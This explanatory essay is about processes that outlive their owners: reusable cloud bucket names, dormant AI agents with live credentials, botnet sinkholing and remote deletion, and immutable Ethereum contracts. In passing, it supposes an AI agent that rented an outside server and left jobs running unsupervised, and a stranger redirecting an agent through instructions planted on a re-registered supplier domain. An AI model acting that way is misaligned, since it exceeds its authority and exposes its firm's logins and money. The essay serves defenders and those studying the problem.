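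An administrator can also choose to leave the dependants running, for instance to replace a ReplicaSet without interrupting the program. These dependants are called "orphan objects" in Kubernetes, although the administrator may know what each one does.

Cascading deletion depends on accurate records. An owner reference generally can't cross from one namespace, or section of the system, to another. If someone writes one that does, Kubernetes treats the owner as absent and may delete the dependant even though its owner is running. A "finalizer" offers some protection by delaying a deletion until a condition is met. For example, if an administrator tries to delete a storage volume that a pod is still using, the volume stays until the pod releases it.

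If A had started its sub-agents as Kubernetes objects with owner references, deleting A would also have removed B, C and D. But someone would still have had to decide to delete A, and doing so would not have removed the server that C rented elsewhere.

### When a deleted name becomes available

Deleting a bucket can be more dangerous than keeping it if other programs still request its files. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* warns that other customers can reuse a bucket's name in the shared namespace after the original owner deletes the bucket. A DNS record or an old download link contains only the name, so it would then lead to the new bucket. Kubernetes avoids this confusion by using unique identifiers, so a new ReplicaSet with an old name would have a different identifier.

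AWS suggests adding a long random string to a bucket's name so that strangers can't easily guess it in advance, but they can still copy the name from an old link later. Random names are safer if the provider assigns them and customers can't choose their own. Frieß and colleagues attribute the absence of hijacks at Google Cloud to such a rule. They also recommend that providers refuse to reissue recently released names.

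On 12 March 2026, AWS began letting customers create buckets in a namespace reserved for their own account, where nobody else can claim a name (*Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026). heise's *AWS S3* reports that this ends the squatting problem for new buckets, though it protects only those whose creators choose the new option, because AWS still creates buckets in the shared namespace by default. It doesn't protect names already used in old software, or help with Azure, which hosted more than half of the hijacked content that Frieß and colleagues found.

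To protect itself, a firm should first remove the DNS record and any links it controls, then suspend the resource and watch for remaining requests, and finally delete it. The logs can also help the firm find whoever still depends on the resource. Some of the requests watchTowr received included account names that identified employees of the company that had abandoned the bucket. If requests continue, the firm can keep the empty bucket indefinitely, but someone has to own it. watchTowr paid less than $2 per bucket per month, including heavy use of the logs.

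watchTowr met that problem itself when it wanted to dispose of its 150 names. It returned a few to vendors it already knew, but in other cases it could not be sure of finding the right person in a company of thousands, and handing a bucket to the wrong one might have helped an attacker. AWS took over nearly all of them and withdrew the names from circulation. Defenders also take over expired domains that botnets once used.

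### Retiring dormant agents

An inactive AI agent costs less to keep than an inactive server, but it may be more dangerous because it still has permission to act. According to Pogorelec, Arrakis Security, which sells security services, reported in October 2026 that 70% of its customers' agents were connected to at least one sensitive service, such as cloud storage, and that 19% used non-expiring keys or tokens written into their settings. Switching off such an agent doesn't disable a key that somebody has already copied, so a firm must suspend the agent's credentials too.

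In the same figures, about 32% of the enabled agents had last run between 60 and 180 days earlier, so the choice of inactivity cutoff makes a large difference. A firm that deleted every agent after 60 days of inactivity would remove all of these, including any that prepare quarterly reports. Waiting 180 days would spare them but leave orphaned agents with working credentials for four more months. Suspending agents at 60 days and deleting them much later is a reasonable compromise for those that nobody needs urgently.

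AWS's *Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl* recommends registering each agent's purpose, owner, deployment date and dependencies, recording when it last ran, and sending inactive agents to their owners for review. The owner should first check whether the agent is seasonal or reserved for emergencies, such as one used for tax season or disaster recovery. Its companion, *Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, adds that a firm should check what depends on an agent before retiring it, and revoke the agent's permissions when retiring it. The advice is sensible, but AWS sells the registry it recommends and offers no results from firms that followed the advice. The review also relies on the owner to respond, and an orphaned agent by definition has no owner who can be expected to do so.

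*Control 3.6*, part of an unofficial framework for financial firms that use Microsoft's agents, notes that Microsoft's list of "ownerless" agents covers only those with no assigned owner, so an agent still assigned to a departed employee would not appear. Under the framework, firms therefore also check for departed owners, sponsors and creators, deleted environments, and long inactivity, usually 90 days. The firm then gives the agent a new owner, disables it or deletes it. A director and the compliance department must approve the deletion of the riskiest agents, but these agents are suspended automatically if nobody resolves the case in time.

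At Ana's firm, these checks would find A through the record of her departure. If nobody had registered D, a separate search might find it by comparing the registry with what was running. Finding C's server would still depend on someone in accounts asking what the charge was for.

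## Cleaning up botnets whose operators are gone

Ana's firm has the authority to switch off an orphaned agent it finds on its own systems. Botnets are harder to clean up because the infected computers, or bots, belong to thousands of strangers. Each owner is entitled to remove the malicious software (malware) but usually doesn't know it is there. If the operator who controls the bots remotely is in prison or has lost interest, the malware is orphaned on every machine whose owner hasn't noticed it.

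### What a bot does when nobody answers

Bots receive their orders through a command channel. In the simplest design, the malware contains a server's address and contacts it at intervals for instructions. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, sworn by an FBI agent in December 2024, describes this design in PlugX, a family of Windows malware. PlugX changes the computer's settings so that it starts whenever the computer does, then sends a request to its command server. If the server is gone, the request fails, but the malware stays on the computer and can try again. This is useful to an operator whose server is only down temporarily.

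Worms are malware that copies itself from one computer to another without needing orders. The Conficker worm searched the internet for vulnerable machines, and one version of PlugX copies itself onto any USB flash drive plugged into an infected computer. Both can infect new machines years after their operators have stopped paying attention.

Whether a worm dies out then depends on two rates. Let *I* be the number of infected computers. Suppose that in an average week each one infects *λ* others, and that people clean, replace or throw away a fraction *μ* of the infected machines. The weekly change is

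$$\Delta I = (\lambda - \mu)\,I$$

The infected population grows if *λ* is larger than *μ*, holds steady if they are equal, and shrinks if *λ* is smaller. With 1,000 infected computers, *λ* = 0.02 and *μ* = 0.03, the worm gains 20 computers and loses 30 in the first week. In practice *λ* falls over time, because a worm that has already infected most of the vulnerable computers has few left to find.

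This formula doesn't include the operator. Arresting the operator or seizing the command channel prevents new orders, which may be the most urgent task, but it doesn't slow a worm's spread or clean infected computers.

### Seizing Conficker's domains

Conficker is the best-documented example. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) traces its history from November 2008, when it began exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. About a third of computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Conficker also turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, which made infected machines less likely to recover by themselves.

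Every day, each Conficker bot calculated a list of 250 domain names and tried to connect to them, so the botnet's command channel had no fixed address. The operators could calculate the same list and needed to register only one of the names to reach their bots, while defenders had to block all 250. In late January 2009, Microsoft, several domain registries, antivirus companies and academic researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. Researchers had worked out how the malware generated its lists, so the group could register or block each day's names before the operators could use them.

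The group made two small mistakes in March, and the operators used them to reach some of the bots and install a new version. The new version generated 50,000 domain names a day across about a hundred top-level domains (such as .com), and could also get updates directly from other bots. In April, these bots began offering people a fake antivirus program for $50 to $100 a copy, and close to a million people bought it. Police in several countries arrested members of the ring behind the program in 2011, but the number of infected computers had already begun to fall before the arrests.

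The group pointed many of the seized names at sinkholes, which are servers that defenders run to receive the traffic that bots send to their former controller. A sinkhole records which computers connect and when, but sends them no orders. These records give defenders a list of infected computers that they could not get any other way.

### Counting computers from their addresses

The list is imprecise because a sinkhole records internet addresses, not computers. Many German internet providers gave each customer a new address every 24 hours, so one infected computer could appear under seven addresses in a week, while a Dutch customer might keep the same address for months. Counting a week's addresses would therefore make Germany's problem look far worse than the Netherlands', even if both countries had the same number of infected machines. Counting addresses can also miss infections, because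 many computers may share one address.

Asghari and colleagues reduced this bias by averaging the number of different addresses seen each hour, since few computers change address within an hour. The hourly count misses machines that are switched off, but this has little effect on the measured rate of decline if the share switched off stays about the same from year to year. They also excluded periods when the sinkholes were down, and left out India and Malaysia, where providers' handling of traffic made the counts unreliable. The remaining data covered 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014.

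In each country, the infected population grew quickly, levelled off and then declined, with most peaks around the end of 2010. From its peak, *H*, at time *t*ₚ, the decline followed the curve

$$I(t) = H e^{-\gamma (t - t_p)}$$

The median value of *γ* was 0.009 a week, which means a yearly decline of

$$1 - e^{-0.009 \times 52} \approx 37\%$$

A botnet that shrinks by about 37% a year halves in about 18 months, and one with a million machines needs almost 15 years to fall to a thousand. The slowest countries cleaned up about 23% of their infected machines a year, and the fastest more than 50%.

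In the simple model above, *γ* corresponds to *μ* − *λ*, so the 37% is a net figure. It could reflect slow cleaning with no new infections, or much faster cleaning partly offset by new infections. Asghari and colleagues tried to estimate the cleaning and infection rates separately with standard epidemic models, but for some countries very different values fitted the data equally well. Reinfection certainly happened. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, reported that organisations had cleaned their computers and then found Conficker back after a restart, and it built a "vaccination tool" to prevent this.

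### National campaigns with no visible effect

Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Japan, had programmes to help people clean infected computers. Typically, a national centre collected data from sinkholes and other sources, passed it to internet providers so they could warn their customers, and offered help with removal. The German centre had a website with free tools, a forum and a call centre.

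Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in the countries that ran cleanup campaigns. A test comparing the two groups gave a *p*-value of 0.54, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up about half the time even if the campaigns had no effect. But only a handful of countries had campaigns, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010.

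The campaigns were at least aimed at the right networks. In nearly all the countries that had them, most infected computers were on the networks of ordinary internet providers, which the centres worked with. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had sent the providers data on Conficker. Perhaps the providers did little with it, because warning customers costs money and the working group had already neutralised the botnet.

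That would have been a mistake, since a computer that still has Conficker after several years is probably open to other malware. Asghari and colleagues compared their Conficker data with sinkhole data for GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, and found that 15% of the GameoverZeus IP addresses also appeared in the Conficker data. Changing and shared addresses may inflate that figure, but comparing the lists day by day still gave 6%, which is high for two infections that each affected a small share of the public.

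Warnings also have limits. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers had ignored repeated notices and others had been reinfected soon after removing the worm. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected, so infected machines were less likely to be replaced or upgraded than the average computer running those systems. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some may have been forgotten devices that nobody was using.

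Differences in wealth and software use had much more to do with how bad the outbreak became. A country's level of technological development and its rate of software piracy together explained 78% of the variation in peak infections, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their software. Although this result doesn't cover the speed of the clean-up, it suggests that automatic updates prevent more infections than are removed by sending letters to customers.

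Nearly a million machines were still infected when Asghari and colleagues wrote. In about 2015, nearly seven years after the worm appeared, DomainTools, a company that tracks domain names, reported more than 700,000 infected addresses. If that number fell by 37% a year, roughly 4,000 would remain by late 2026. This projection may well be too low, because the computers that have stayed infected longest are likely to be the ones that nobody maintains.

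### A seven-dollar command server

Conficker's defenders had to seize hundreds of domain names a day, but Aimé and Meslay, at the French security company Sekoia, needed only one IP address to take over a PlugX botnet (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). The version of PlugX that spreads on flash drives dates from about 2020, and the copies they targeted all contacted that address. When they checked it in September 2023, no machine responded. They acquired the address for $7 and set up a simple server there, which was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second.

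Over six months, the sinkhole logged more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. The daily figure better indicates the number of infected computers, for the same reason that Asghari and colleagues preferred an hourly count. Even this lower figure surprised Sekoia, which The Record quotes as having expected "a few thousand victims".

The FBI attributes this version of PlugX to Mustang Panda, a group of hackers that it says works for the Chinese government. The group was still active in 2024, when its targets included European shipping companies, according to a US Department of Justice affidavit. But it had stopped using this server, and tens of thousands of infected computers were still contacting the server's address for commands.

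Anyone who rented the address could have answered the infected computers. PlugX encrypts its messages with a key, but part of the key is in every copy of the malware and the server supplies the rest. The malware cannot check that the server belongs to Mustang Panda. Aimé and Meslay, or the next customer to rent the address, could therefore have made the infected computers upload their files or install new malware.

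Sekoia could stop others from using the address for as long as it kept paying for it. But the worm would keep spreading, and anyone who could intercept the traffic on its way to Sekoia could still take control. Aimé and Meslay found two ways to remove the worm.

PlugX has a built-in command that makes it delete itself, and the server could trigger it by sending each bot the same single reply. But any infected flash drive stays infected and can put PlugX back on the same computer the next day.

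The other was to send a small program of their own, which took six replies. It removed PlugX from the computer and from any infected flash drive plugged into it. The worm hides a drive's contents in a folder, so the program also moved the files back to where the user would expect them. Aimé and Meslay call this method "very intrusive", because it rearranges files on a stranger's drive and deletes data the worm had collected there. It also can't clean infected drives that aren't plugged in when it runs.

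Neither method reaches a computer that is never online. This is a serious gap, because Mustang Panda used flash drives partly to reach computers whose owners had deliberately kept them offline.

### Removing PlugX in France and the United States

Sekoia proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each country's authorities would decide whether to remove PlugX from computers on their own networks. The French operation began on 18 July 2024, according to Cyware's *French Police Push PlugX Malware Self-Destruct Payload to Clean PCs* (2024), and the national cybersecurity agency was to notify victims in France individually.

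Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's records, 22 expressed interest in removal, and ten went through with it, under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor's office and a cybercrime unit of the French gendarmerie. Sekoia built a website where officials could select the networks or addresses to clean. The campaign mostly used the self-delete command because it was less intrusive. It sent 59,475 replies to 5,539 addresses, or about 11 per address, so the number of replies is not a count of cleaned computers. Some addresses probably had many infected machines behind them, and some machines may have been reinfected from a flash drive.

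The fall from 34 countries to ten suggests that law was more of an obstacle than technology, since deleting the malware from a computer took only one reply from the server. In the United States, the FBI relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets one federal judge authorise remote searches across the country when computers in at least five judicial districts have been damaged without authorisation. French police controlled the server by this time. When an infected computer called in, the server requested its address and sent the self-delete command if the computer appeared to be in the United States.

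Each warrant lasted 14 days, and a computer could be cleaned only if it contacted the command server during that time. The FBI therefore kept asking for new warrants, and judges issued nine between August 2024 and the operation's end on 3 January 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

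For comparison, at least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. One computer can use many addresses in a year, so this doesn't mean that the operation missed nine computers in ten. But in December, after sending the command for almost four months, the FBI still believed that many American computers were infected.

### Andromeda's new controller

Malware that no longer has an operator is still worth removing because it can keep turning up on people's computers, as the Andromeda botnet did. Andromeda was an ordinary criminal tool, widespread in the early 2010s, that also spread on USB drives. Police arrested its alleged mastermind in 2017, but the malware kept turning up. Computer Weekly reports that in 2021 it was on refurbished laptops that a British government scheme had given to vulnerable children.

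In December 2021, somebody at a Ukrainian organisation plugged in an infected USB drive and opened what looked like a folder. This installed a version of Andromeda that was at least eight years old, which began contacting its old command domains. One of those domains had expired, and an unknown buyer registered it again on 19 January 2022.

The security company Mandiant concluded that the buyer was probably Turla, a hacking group whose work it links to Russian intelligence priorities. The buyer had re-registered at least three of Andromeda's expired domains. For months, it did little except collect information about the computers that connected to them. Then, on 6 September 2022, it sent the Ukrainian computer a program for surveying its network, and two days later it sent a program for stealing documents. It took only files from 2021 onward.

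Mandiant saw Andromeda on computers in many industries but found Turla's software in only one case. Turla seems to have sorted through other people's old infections and picked a victim it wanted. It did not have to break in, because criminals with different aims had done so years before. Strangers who registered the released cloud names posed a similar risk, but mostly to a firm's visitors, whereas registering Andromeda's domains gave control of the infected computers.

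This is one case, and the attribution to Turla is a judgement, but there is little doubt that the takeover happened. Together with Sekoia's $7 purchase, it shows that an abandoned botnet can be cheap to acquire, and the old operator's arrest did not change that.

### Cutting bots off without cleaning them

Police can also stop malware without deleting it, which goes further than listening at a sinkhole. In 2011, a US federal court let the government replace the command servers of Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords, and send the malware on infected American computers a command to stop running. Coreflood started again whenever a computer restarted, so the replacement servers had to keep repeating the command. The FBI removed the malware only from computers whose owners had consented.

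The 2021 operation against Emotet changed more. Emotet spread mainly by spam email and then installed other malware, such as ransomware. An infection at one North Carolina school district disabled the network for about two weeks and cost more than $1.4 million. In *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, an FBI agent's request to a federal judge, Newman (2021) explains that foreign police had gained access to some of the botnet's servers and replaced a file there with their own. Infected computers downloaded the new file as a routine update, which gave them new encryption keys and replaced the criminals' list of servers to contact with a list of police servers.

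The criminals could then no longer reach those computers. But anything Emotet had already installed, including ransomware, remained. The file also reached only machines that were switched on and requested it. About 2,000 American computers received it in the first three and a half weeks, but thousands of other recently infected computers did not.

Emotet's operators were still active, so this was a struggle for control rather than the cleanup of an abandoned botnet. The same methods are used in both situations, but they differ in what they leave behind.

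| Method | Who acts | Authority | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhole (Conficker) | Companies, researchers, domain registries | Control of the domain or address | The operator's control | The malware, its ability to spread, and the flaw that let it in |
| Remote cut-off (Coreflood, Emotet) | Police | Court order or warrant | The operator's control, or the malware's activity | Other malware already installed |
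| Remote deletion (PlugX) | Police, with a security company's help | Warrant, or a prosecutor's supervision | The malware on computers that call in | Infected flash drives and offline computers |
| Repair by the owner | The computer's owner, sometimes with a provider's help | Ownership | Potentially everything, including the original flaw | Every computer whose owner does nothing |

Having owners repair their own machines is the most thorough method and the only one that raises no question of permission. It works slowly when the owners have noticed nothing wrong, as happened with Conficker.

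### Changing a stranger's computer

The people whose computers the FBI cleaned had not agreed to it, and most did not know their computers were infected. One objection to such cleanups is that a command that works on every test machine might still damage one that is set up unusually, and the police can't tell from an address whether they are dealing with a teenager's laptop or a hospital's equipment. The other is that letting a government enter private computers to delete something harmful sets a precedent for entering them to delete something else.

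In April 2021, the FBI extended this precedent by using the same rule to seek permission to remove web shells, small programs that give an attacker remote access, from privately owned Microsoft Exchange mail servers. The US Department of Justice (2021) published the application. The rule covers searching computers and seizing or copying information. Deleting malware counts as seizing it, which is a rather strained description of what happened.

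The PlugX warrants barred the FBI from collecting the contents of anyone's computer or changing anything beyond the steps they listed, and required it to return to a judge every two weeks. The FBI had tested the self-delete command and confirmed that it did not affect legitimate files. In early 2024, the US Department of Justice acted against Moobot, a botnet of internet routers that Russian military hackers had taken over from criminals. It changed the routers' settings to keep the hackers out, and the routers' owners could reverse the changes.

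Deletion can't be undone if it goes wrong, which is one reason to prefer a tested command already in the malware over a new program like Sekoia's.

Notice to the owners was the weakest of the protections. The FBI applied for its PlugX warrants under seal and asked to delay telling anyone, because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the malware. Owners therefore could not object beforehand. Afterwards, the FBI published a general announcement and asked internet providers to inform the affected customers, who may have been no more attentive than the Conficker victims were.

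The case for deleting PlugX was still strong. The owners of the infected computers had no use for the malware, and leaving it in place would have kept their machines open to whoever next controlled the address. The case would be weaker for a program doing something the computer's owner needed.

### How far this carries over to AI agents

Botnets show that a process can outlast the people behind it without intelligence or a wish to survive. Conficker lasted for years by following fixed rules on neglected computers. C's nightly job could last just as long if the server charges kept going through on the card.

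Most of the remedies depended on a command channel that defenders could seize. An AI agent that uses a model on a supplier's servers has a similar weak point, because the supplier can refuse its requests. A refusal would stop C from planning new purchases, but it would not stop a script that C had already left running. An agent that runs its model on its own machine does not have this weak point.

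Orphaned agents would also be harder to find and to stop in bulk. Every copy of PlugX that Sekoia studied contacted the same address and responded to the same self-delete command. C, by contrast, visits ordinary suppliers' websites, and an orphaned agent at another firm would probably run different software with different permissions. Some of an orphaned agent's work might still be useful, so a blanket order to delete such agents could do damage.

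The Andromeda case applies to C more directly. If one of C's suppliers went out of business and its domain expired, a stranger could register the domain and publish instructions where C looks for prices. If C followed them, the stranger could use C's login and the company card without having to infect anything.

The infection model applies to any agents that start other agents, even if they can't copy themselves to new machines, which some AI tests ask them to do. For agents, *λ* is the rate at which each orphaned agent starts new ones, and *μ* is the rate at which orphaned agents end. Conficker's *μ* depended on millions of people noticing a problem or buying a new computer. An enforced time limit that sub-agents can't outlast would end orphaned agents even if nobody noticed them.

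## Smart contracts that no one can switch off

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers each keep a full copy of. Anyone can look it up, which makes it much easier to find than PlugX, which most affected users didn't know they had. On Ethereum, the most popular blockchain for such programs, a contract has its own address and can hold the network's currency, ether, which it pays out according to its code. Often nobody can remove a contract from the blockchain.

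Unlike a nightly scheduled job, an Ethereum contract can't start itself. It runs only when somebody sends a transaction to its address and pays a fee, called gas, for the computation. One contract can call another, but a person or a program with a wallet, such as an AI agent, has to send the first transaction.

The creator pays once to put the contract's code on the blockchain. Every full copy of the blockchain then includes the code, so no server company can shut it down. The contract does nothing between transactions and costs its creator nothing, so an unpaid bill can't shut it down either. A stranger who pays the gas fee can use the contract ten years after its creator has died.

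### Administrator keys, lost keys and no keys

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), an American appeals court opinion, divides smart contracts into "mutable" ones, which some person or group can change, and "immutable" ones, which nobody can. Developers usually make a contract changeable by splitting it in two. The first part holds the money and passes each request to the second, which contains the instructions. Whoever has the administrator key can direct the first part to new instructions. Some keys give narrower powers, such as pausing withdrawals.

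Suppose Ana's firm pays its suppliers through a smart contract that an administrator can correct or pause, and the only administrator key is on Ana's laptop. If the firm wipes the laptop after she leaves, it can no longer do either, and the contract will go on paying anyone who meets its conditions. The contract will still list an administrator. The blockchain shows only that the key hasn't signed anything recently, which would also be true if Ana were on holiday. A thief who had copied the key could also start using it years later.

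Developers can also leave out the administrator key or permanently give up its powers. Users often like this because nobody can then change the terms or take their money, but nobody can fix a bug either.

Some contracts let the wrong person become their owner. *Finding The Greedy, Prodigal, and Suicidal Contracts at Scale* (Nikolić, Kolluri and colleagues, 2018) describes a contract whose setup function had the wrong name. Ethereum should have run the function only once, at launch, to record the creator as owner, but the wrong name left it open to the public, and anyone who called it became the owner. A similar flaw led to the best-known accident of this kind.

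### The Parity library

Parity Technologies made software for Ethereum, including "multi-signature" wallets, which release money only when enough of their owners approve. In July 2017, thieves took $32 million in ether from these wallets, and Parity published corrected code the next day. In the new version, each wallet was a small contract that held its own ether and list of owners. Most of the instructions were in a single library contract that all the wallets shared, and each wallet had the library's address written into its code.

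Parity had built the library by changing the older, audited wallet code as little as possible. According to the company's post-mortem, which Sophos quotes, the library therefore still worked like a wallet. It kept the function for retiring a wallet by destroying it, and it still needed someone to initialise it. Nobody had done so, so the library had no owner.

On 6 November 2017, a user called devops199 sent the library two instructions. The first initialised it with no co-owners and zero required approvals, which made devops199 its only owner. The second made the library destroy itself, which needed no one else's approval. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* describes this as an accident.

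The wallets still held their ether, and their owners still had the keys. But every function able to change anything was in the library, according to Parity's explanation, quoted in Packet Storm's *Ethereum Wallets Worth 280M Accidentally Frozen By Flaw*. The wallets were now passing their owners' instructions to an address with no code. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Characterizing Erasable Accounts in Ethereum* that a call to a deleted contract returns the code for success, so an owner could sign a withdrawal, pay the gas, see no error and still have the same balance.

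Kubernetes would normally have deleted the wallets along with the library. Instead, the wallets remained, and their owners could still see the money but could not move it.

Parity counted 587 affected wallets holding 513,774 ether, then worth $162 million, according to IBTimes UK. Early reports had put the value at $280 million. By mid-December, the price of ether had risen, and *Parity Proposals' Potential Problems* (Hacking Distributed, 2017) valued the frozen ether at $242 million. Because the dollar value changes with the price, the amount in ether is the more useful figure.

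A single transaction could have prevented this. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* reports that in early August a user of the code-sharing site GitHub pointed out the flaw and recommended that Parity initialise the library itself. Parity didn't, and the library had no owner for another three months, until a stranger took ownership of it.

### The DAO fork

Ethereum's users had reversed a loss once before. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract, and in 2016 an attacker took 3.6 million ether from it, worth about $60 million. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2021) explain the flaw in *Why Do Smart Contracts Self-Destruct?* with a simplified contract that works like a bank. When a customer withdraws ether, the contract sends it first and sets the customer's balance to zero afterwards. If the customer is itself a contract, receiving ether can automatically trigger its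 code, and that code can request another withdrawal. The bank still shows the old balance, so it pays again. This can repeat many times before the bank reaches the line that sets the balance to zero.

The fund's organisers noticed the attack while it was under way but could not stop the contract. But the fund's own rules prevented the attacker from moving the ether elsewhere for several weeks. In July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether into a contract from which investors could claim refunds. This was a hard fork, a change of rules that the old software won't accept. Some users rejected the change and continued with the original record, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

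After the split, everyone who had held ether held it on both networks, and a transaction signed for one could also be valid on the other. In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), the Ethereum Foundation told users to separate their two holdings with a special contract so that nobody could replay their payments on the other network. The fork also copied every contract, including those that people had already abandoned.

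No single person can switch off a smart contract that has no administrator, but the people who run the network can change anything on it, including the contract, if nearly all of them agree.

### Why nobody rescued Parity's wallets

In December 2017, Parity published a draft with four variants of a rescue. According to Hacking Distributed, all four would in general let someone revive a destroyed contract by putting new code at its old address. A stranger might then be able to take over an address that other programs still relied on, as with deleted cloud storage names.

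A later Ethereum Improvement Proposal, *EIP-999*, avoided most of this danger by restoring only the one library, with a patched version that nobody could claim or kill. In the public discussion, one commenter asked how many other people had lost ether through mistakes, and who would choose which of them to rescue. Parity had a lot to gain, and the commenter worried that future applicants would bribe whoever made the choice. Another commenter argued that releasing the ether would take value from everyone else who held some, and would let a privileged minority decide which transactions counted.

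The complaint about redistribution is weaker. If half a million ether becomes unusable, the rest may become slightly more valuable, but the other holders did nothing to earn that gain. The complaint about favouritism is harder to answer, because people who had lost small sums had no company to campaign for them.

Parity's case was also less urgent than the DAO's. Without a fork, the DAO's attacker would soon have been free to spend the money, but Parity's ether would stay where it was however long the network took to act. By 2018 it was also well known that a disputed fork could split the network. Parity's proposal failed to win general agreement, though no authority formally rejected it, and Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has 'no intention of splitting Ethereum' over 513,000 stranded ETH* reports that the company would not make a change that would split the chain.

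### How much money is stuck

Nikolić and colleagues searched 970,898 Ethereum contracts, all those created up to late December 2017, for similar defects. Only about 1% had published source code, so their tool, MAIAN, worked from the compiled code. It treated a contract's inputs as unknowns and searched for a sequence of up to three calls that would lead to a bad result. Allowing several calls mattered because destroying the Parity library took two. The researchers then tested a sample of the flagged contracts on a private copy of the blockchain, where the tests could do no harm.

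| Defect | Contracts flagged | Distinct programs | Share of sample confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps ether with no way to release it | 31,201 | 1,524 | 69% |
| Gives ether to anyone who asks correctly | 1,504 | 438 | 97% |
| Lets anyone destroy it | 1,495 | 403 | 99% |

Across all three groups, about 89% of the 3,759 sampled contracts had the defect. (The paper's abstract gives 3,686 confirmed cases, which would be 98%, so the figures for the separate groups are safer.)

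The 69% combines two groups of programs. MAIAN flagged 1,058 distinct programs that contained no instruction capable of sending ether out. All but one could accept ether, so those 1,057 were certainly traps. The other 466 flagged programs did contain such an instruction, but MAIAN had not found a way to reach it. The researchers read the 25 of these that had published source code, and none was a real trap.

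Many of the traps came from ordinary carelessness. One contract kept a list of verified addresses and never needed money, but it accepted ether from anyone. Solidity, the main language for writing Ethereum contracts, was later changed so that contracts reject payments unless the programmer explicitly allows them. This prevents the mistake in new contracts but does not fix old ones.

The counts overstate the financial damage. Only 46 of the 1,504 contracts that would give ether away held any, and less than 1% of all contracts held more than 99% of the ether in contracts. The researchers also found 853 addresses that held ether but had no code. People and programs had sent ether to 294 of them after the contracts there were destroyed, much as copies of Houseparty's app kept requesting updates from a deleted bucket.

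*CLUE*, a later study by Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), measured about $216 million in permanently locked currency at September 2020 prices, including some $190 million of ether in Parity wallets. It identified 658 wallets that depended on the destroyed library, but only 203 contained anything, so Parity's count of 587 probably included many empty ones. Those 203 held 515,035 ether, about 1,260 more than Parity had reported. Different methods may explain part of the gap, but some people had also kept paying into frozen wallets, one of which received almost 18 ether after the accident.

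Most of the remaining $26 million was tokens (currencies that other contracts issue) held by 173 destroyed contracts. This part of the estimate is less certain because it multiplies each token's last price by the number of tokens, and there may not have been buyers for all of them at that price. The study also found more than 5.9 million destroyed contracts, but that is a poor measure of abandonment. Attackers had created huge numbers of contracts to clog the network. Other people had created useless contracts when gas was cheap so that they could destroy them when it was expensive and get a discount on gas.

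Abandoned accounts also take up space on the computers that store the blockchain. *Characterizing Erasable Accounts* found 508,482 accounts that served no purpose, left over from attacks, programming errors and failed launches. More than 99.9% of them were still in storage. Users can remove a contract only if its code includes a way to destroy it, and many of these accounts had none. All these figures are from 2020 or earlier and don't show how much is stuck today.

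### Ethereum restricts self-destruction

A function that let an owner destroy a contract was the nearest thing Ethereum had to an off switch. It deleted the code and sent any remaining ether to an address the owner chose. Chen and colleagues argue that if the DAO's contract had included such a function, the organisers could have moved the money to safety during the attack.

In a survey about the self-destruct function, 88 of the 996 developers contacted replied, so the answers may not be typical. Two-thirds of those who replied said they would destroy a contract and deploy an updated one if they found a security flaw or wanted to improve it. Those who left the function out mostly worried that an attacker might use it, or that customers wouldn't trust a contract whose owner could take their ether and vanish. Nikolić and colleagues found a contract that shows why customers might worry. If someone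 made a withdrawal more than four weeks after the last investment, the contract destroyed itself, sent all the ether to its owner, and deleted the record of who had invested.

In March 2024, Ethereum adopted EIP-6780, which largely disabled the function. A contract can now delete itself only within the transaction that created it. After that, the function still sends the contract's ether to the chosen address, but the code and data stay and the contract continues to accept calls. The change applies to old contracts as well as new ones.

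Under this rule, devops199's second instruction would have been harmless, because the library's code would have stayed in place and the wallets would have gone on using it. But owners who had relied on the function to retire a contract lost that option. They can still build in a pause, or move the money out and tell people to stay away, but both require an owner who is present and has the key.

### An old contract becomes a liability

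Truebit, a service for checking computations, launched a contract in 2021 that sold its token, TRU. On 8 January 2026, an attacker ordered a huge number of tokens, about 240 million according to Verichains' *Truebit Hack Analysis*, and the contract calculated a price of zero. The attacker exchanged the tokens for 8,535 ether, worth about $26.6 million, in the same transaction.

The cause was integer overflow. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and a result too large for that space can wrap round to a small one, like a car's odometer going from 999,999 to 0. If the largest number that fits is 255, then

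$$250 + 10 = 260 \rightarrow 4$$

Ethereum can handle far larger numbers than this, but the attacker's order was also far larger. According to CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis*, versions of Solidity before 0.8.0 have no built-in check for overflow. Newer versions stop the calculation when overflow occurs. The Truebit contract kept its old arithmetic while the tools for writing contracts improved and attackers learned more, so it became more dangerous without deteriorating.

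Truebit still had a company responsible for it, which contacted the police. Rekt's *Truebit* reports that the company also advised the public not to use the contract, but the warning came too late for token holders because the price had already fallen from $0.16 to almost nothing. Meanwhile, a second attacker had taken at least another $224,000. If the company had dissolved in 2023, nobody would have been there to issue the warning.

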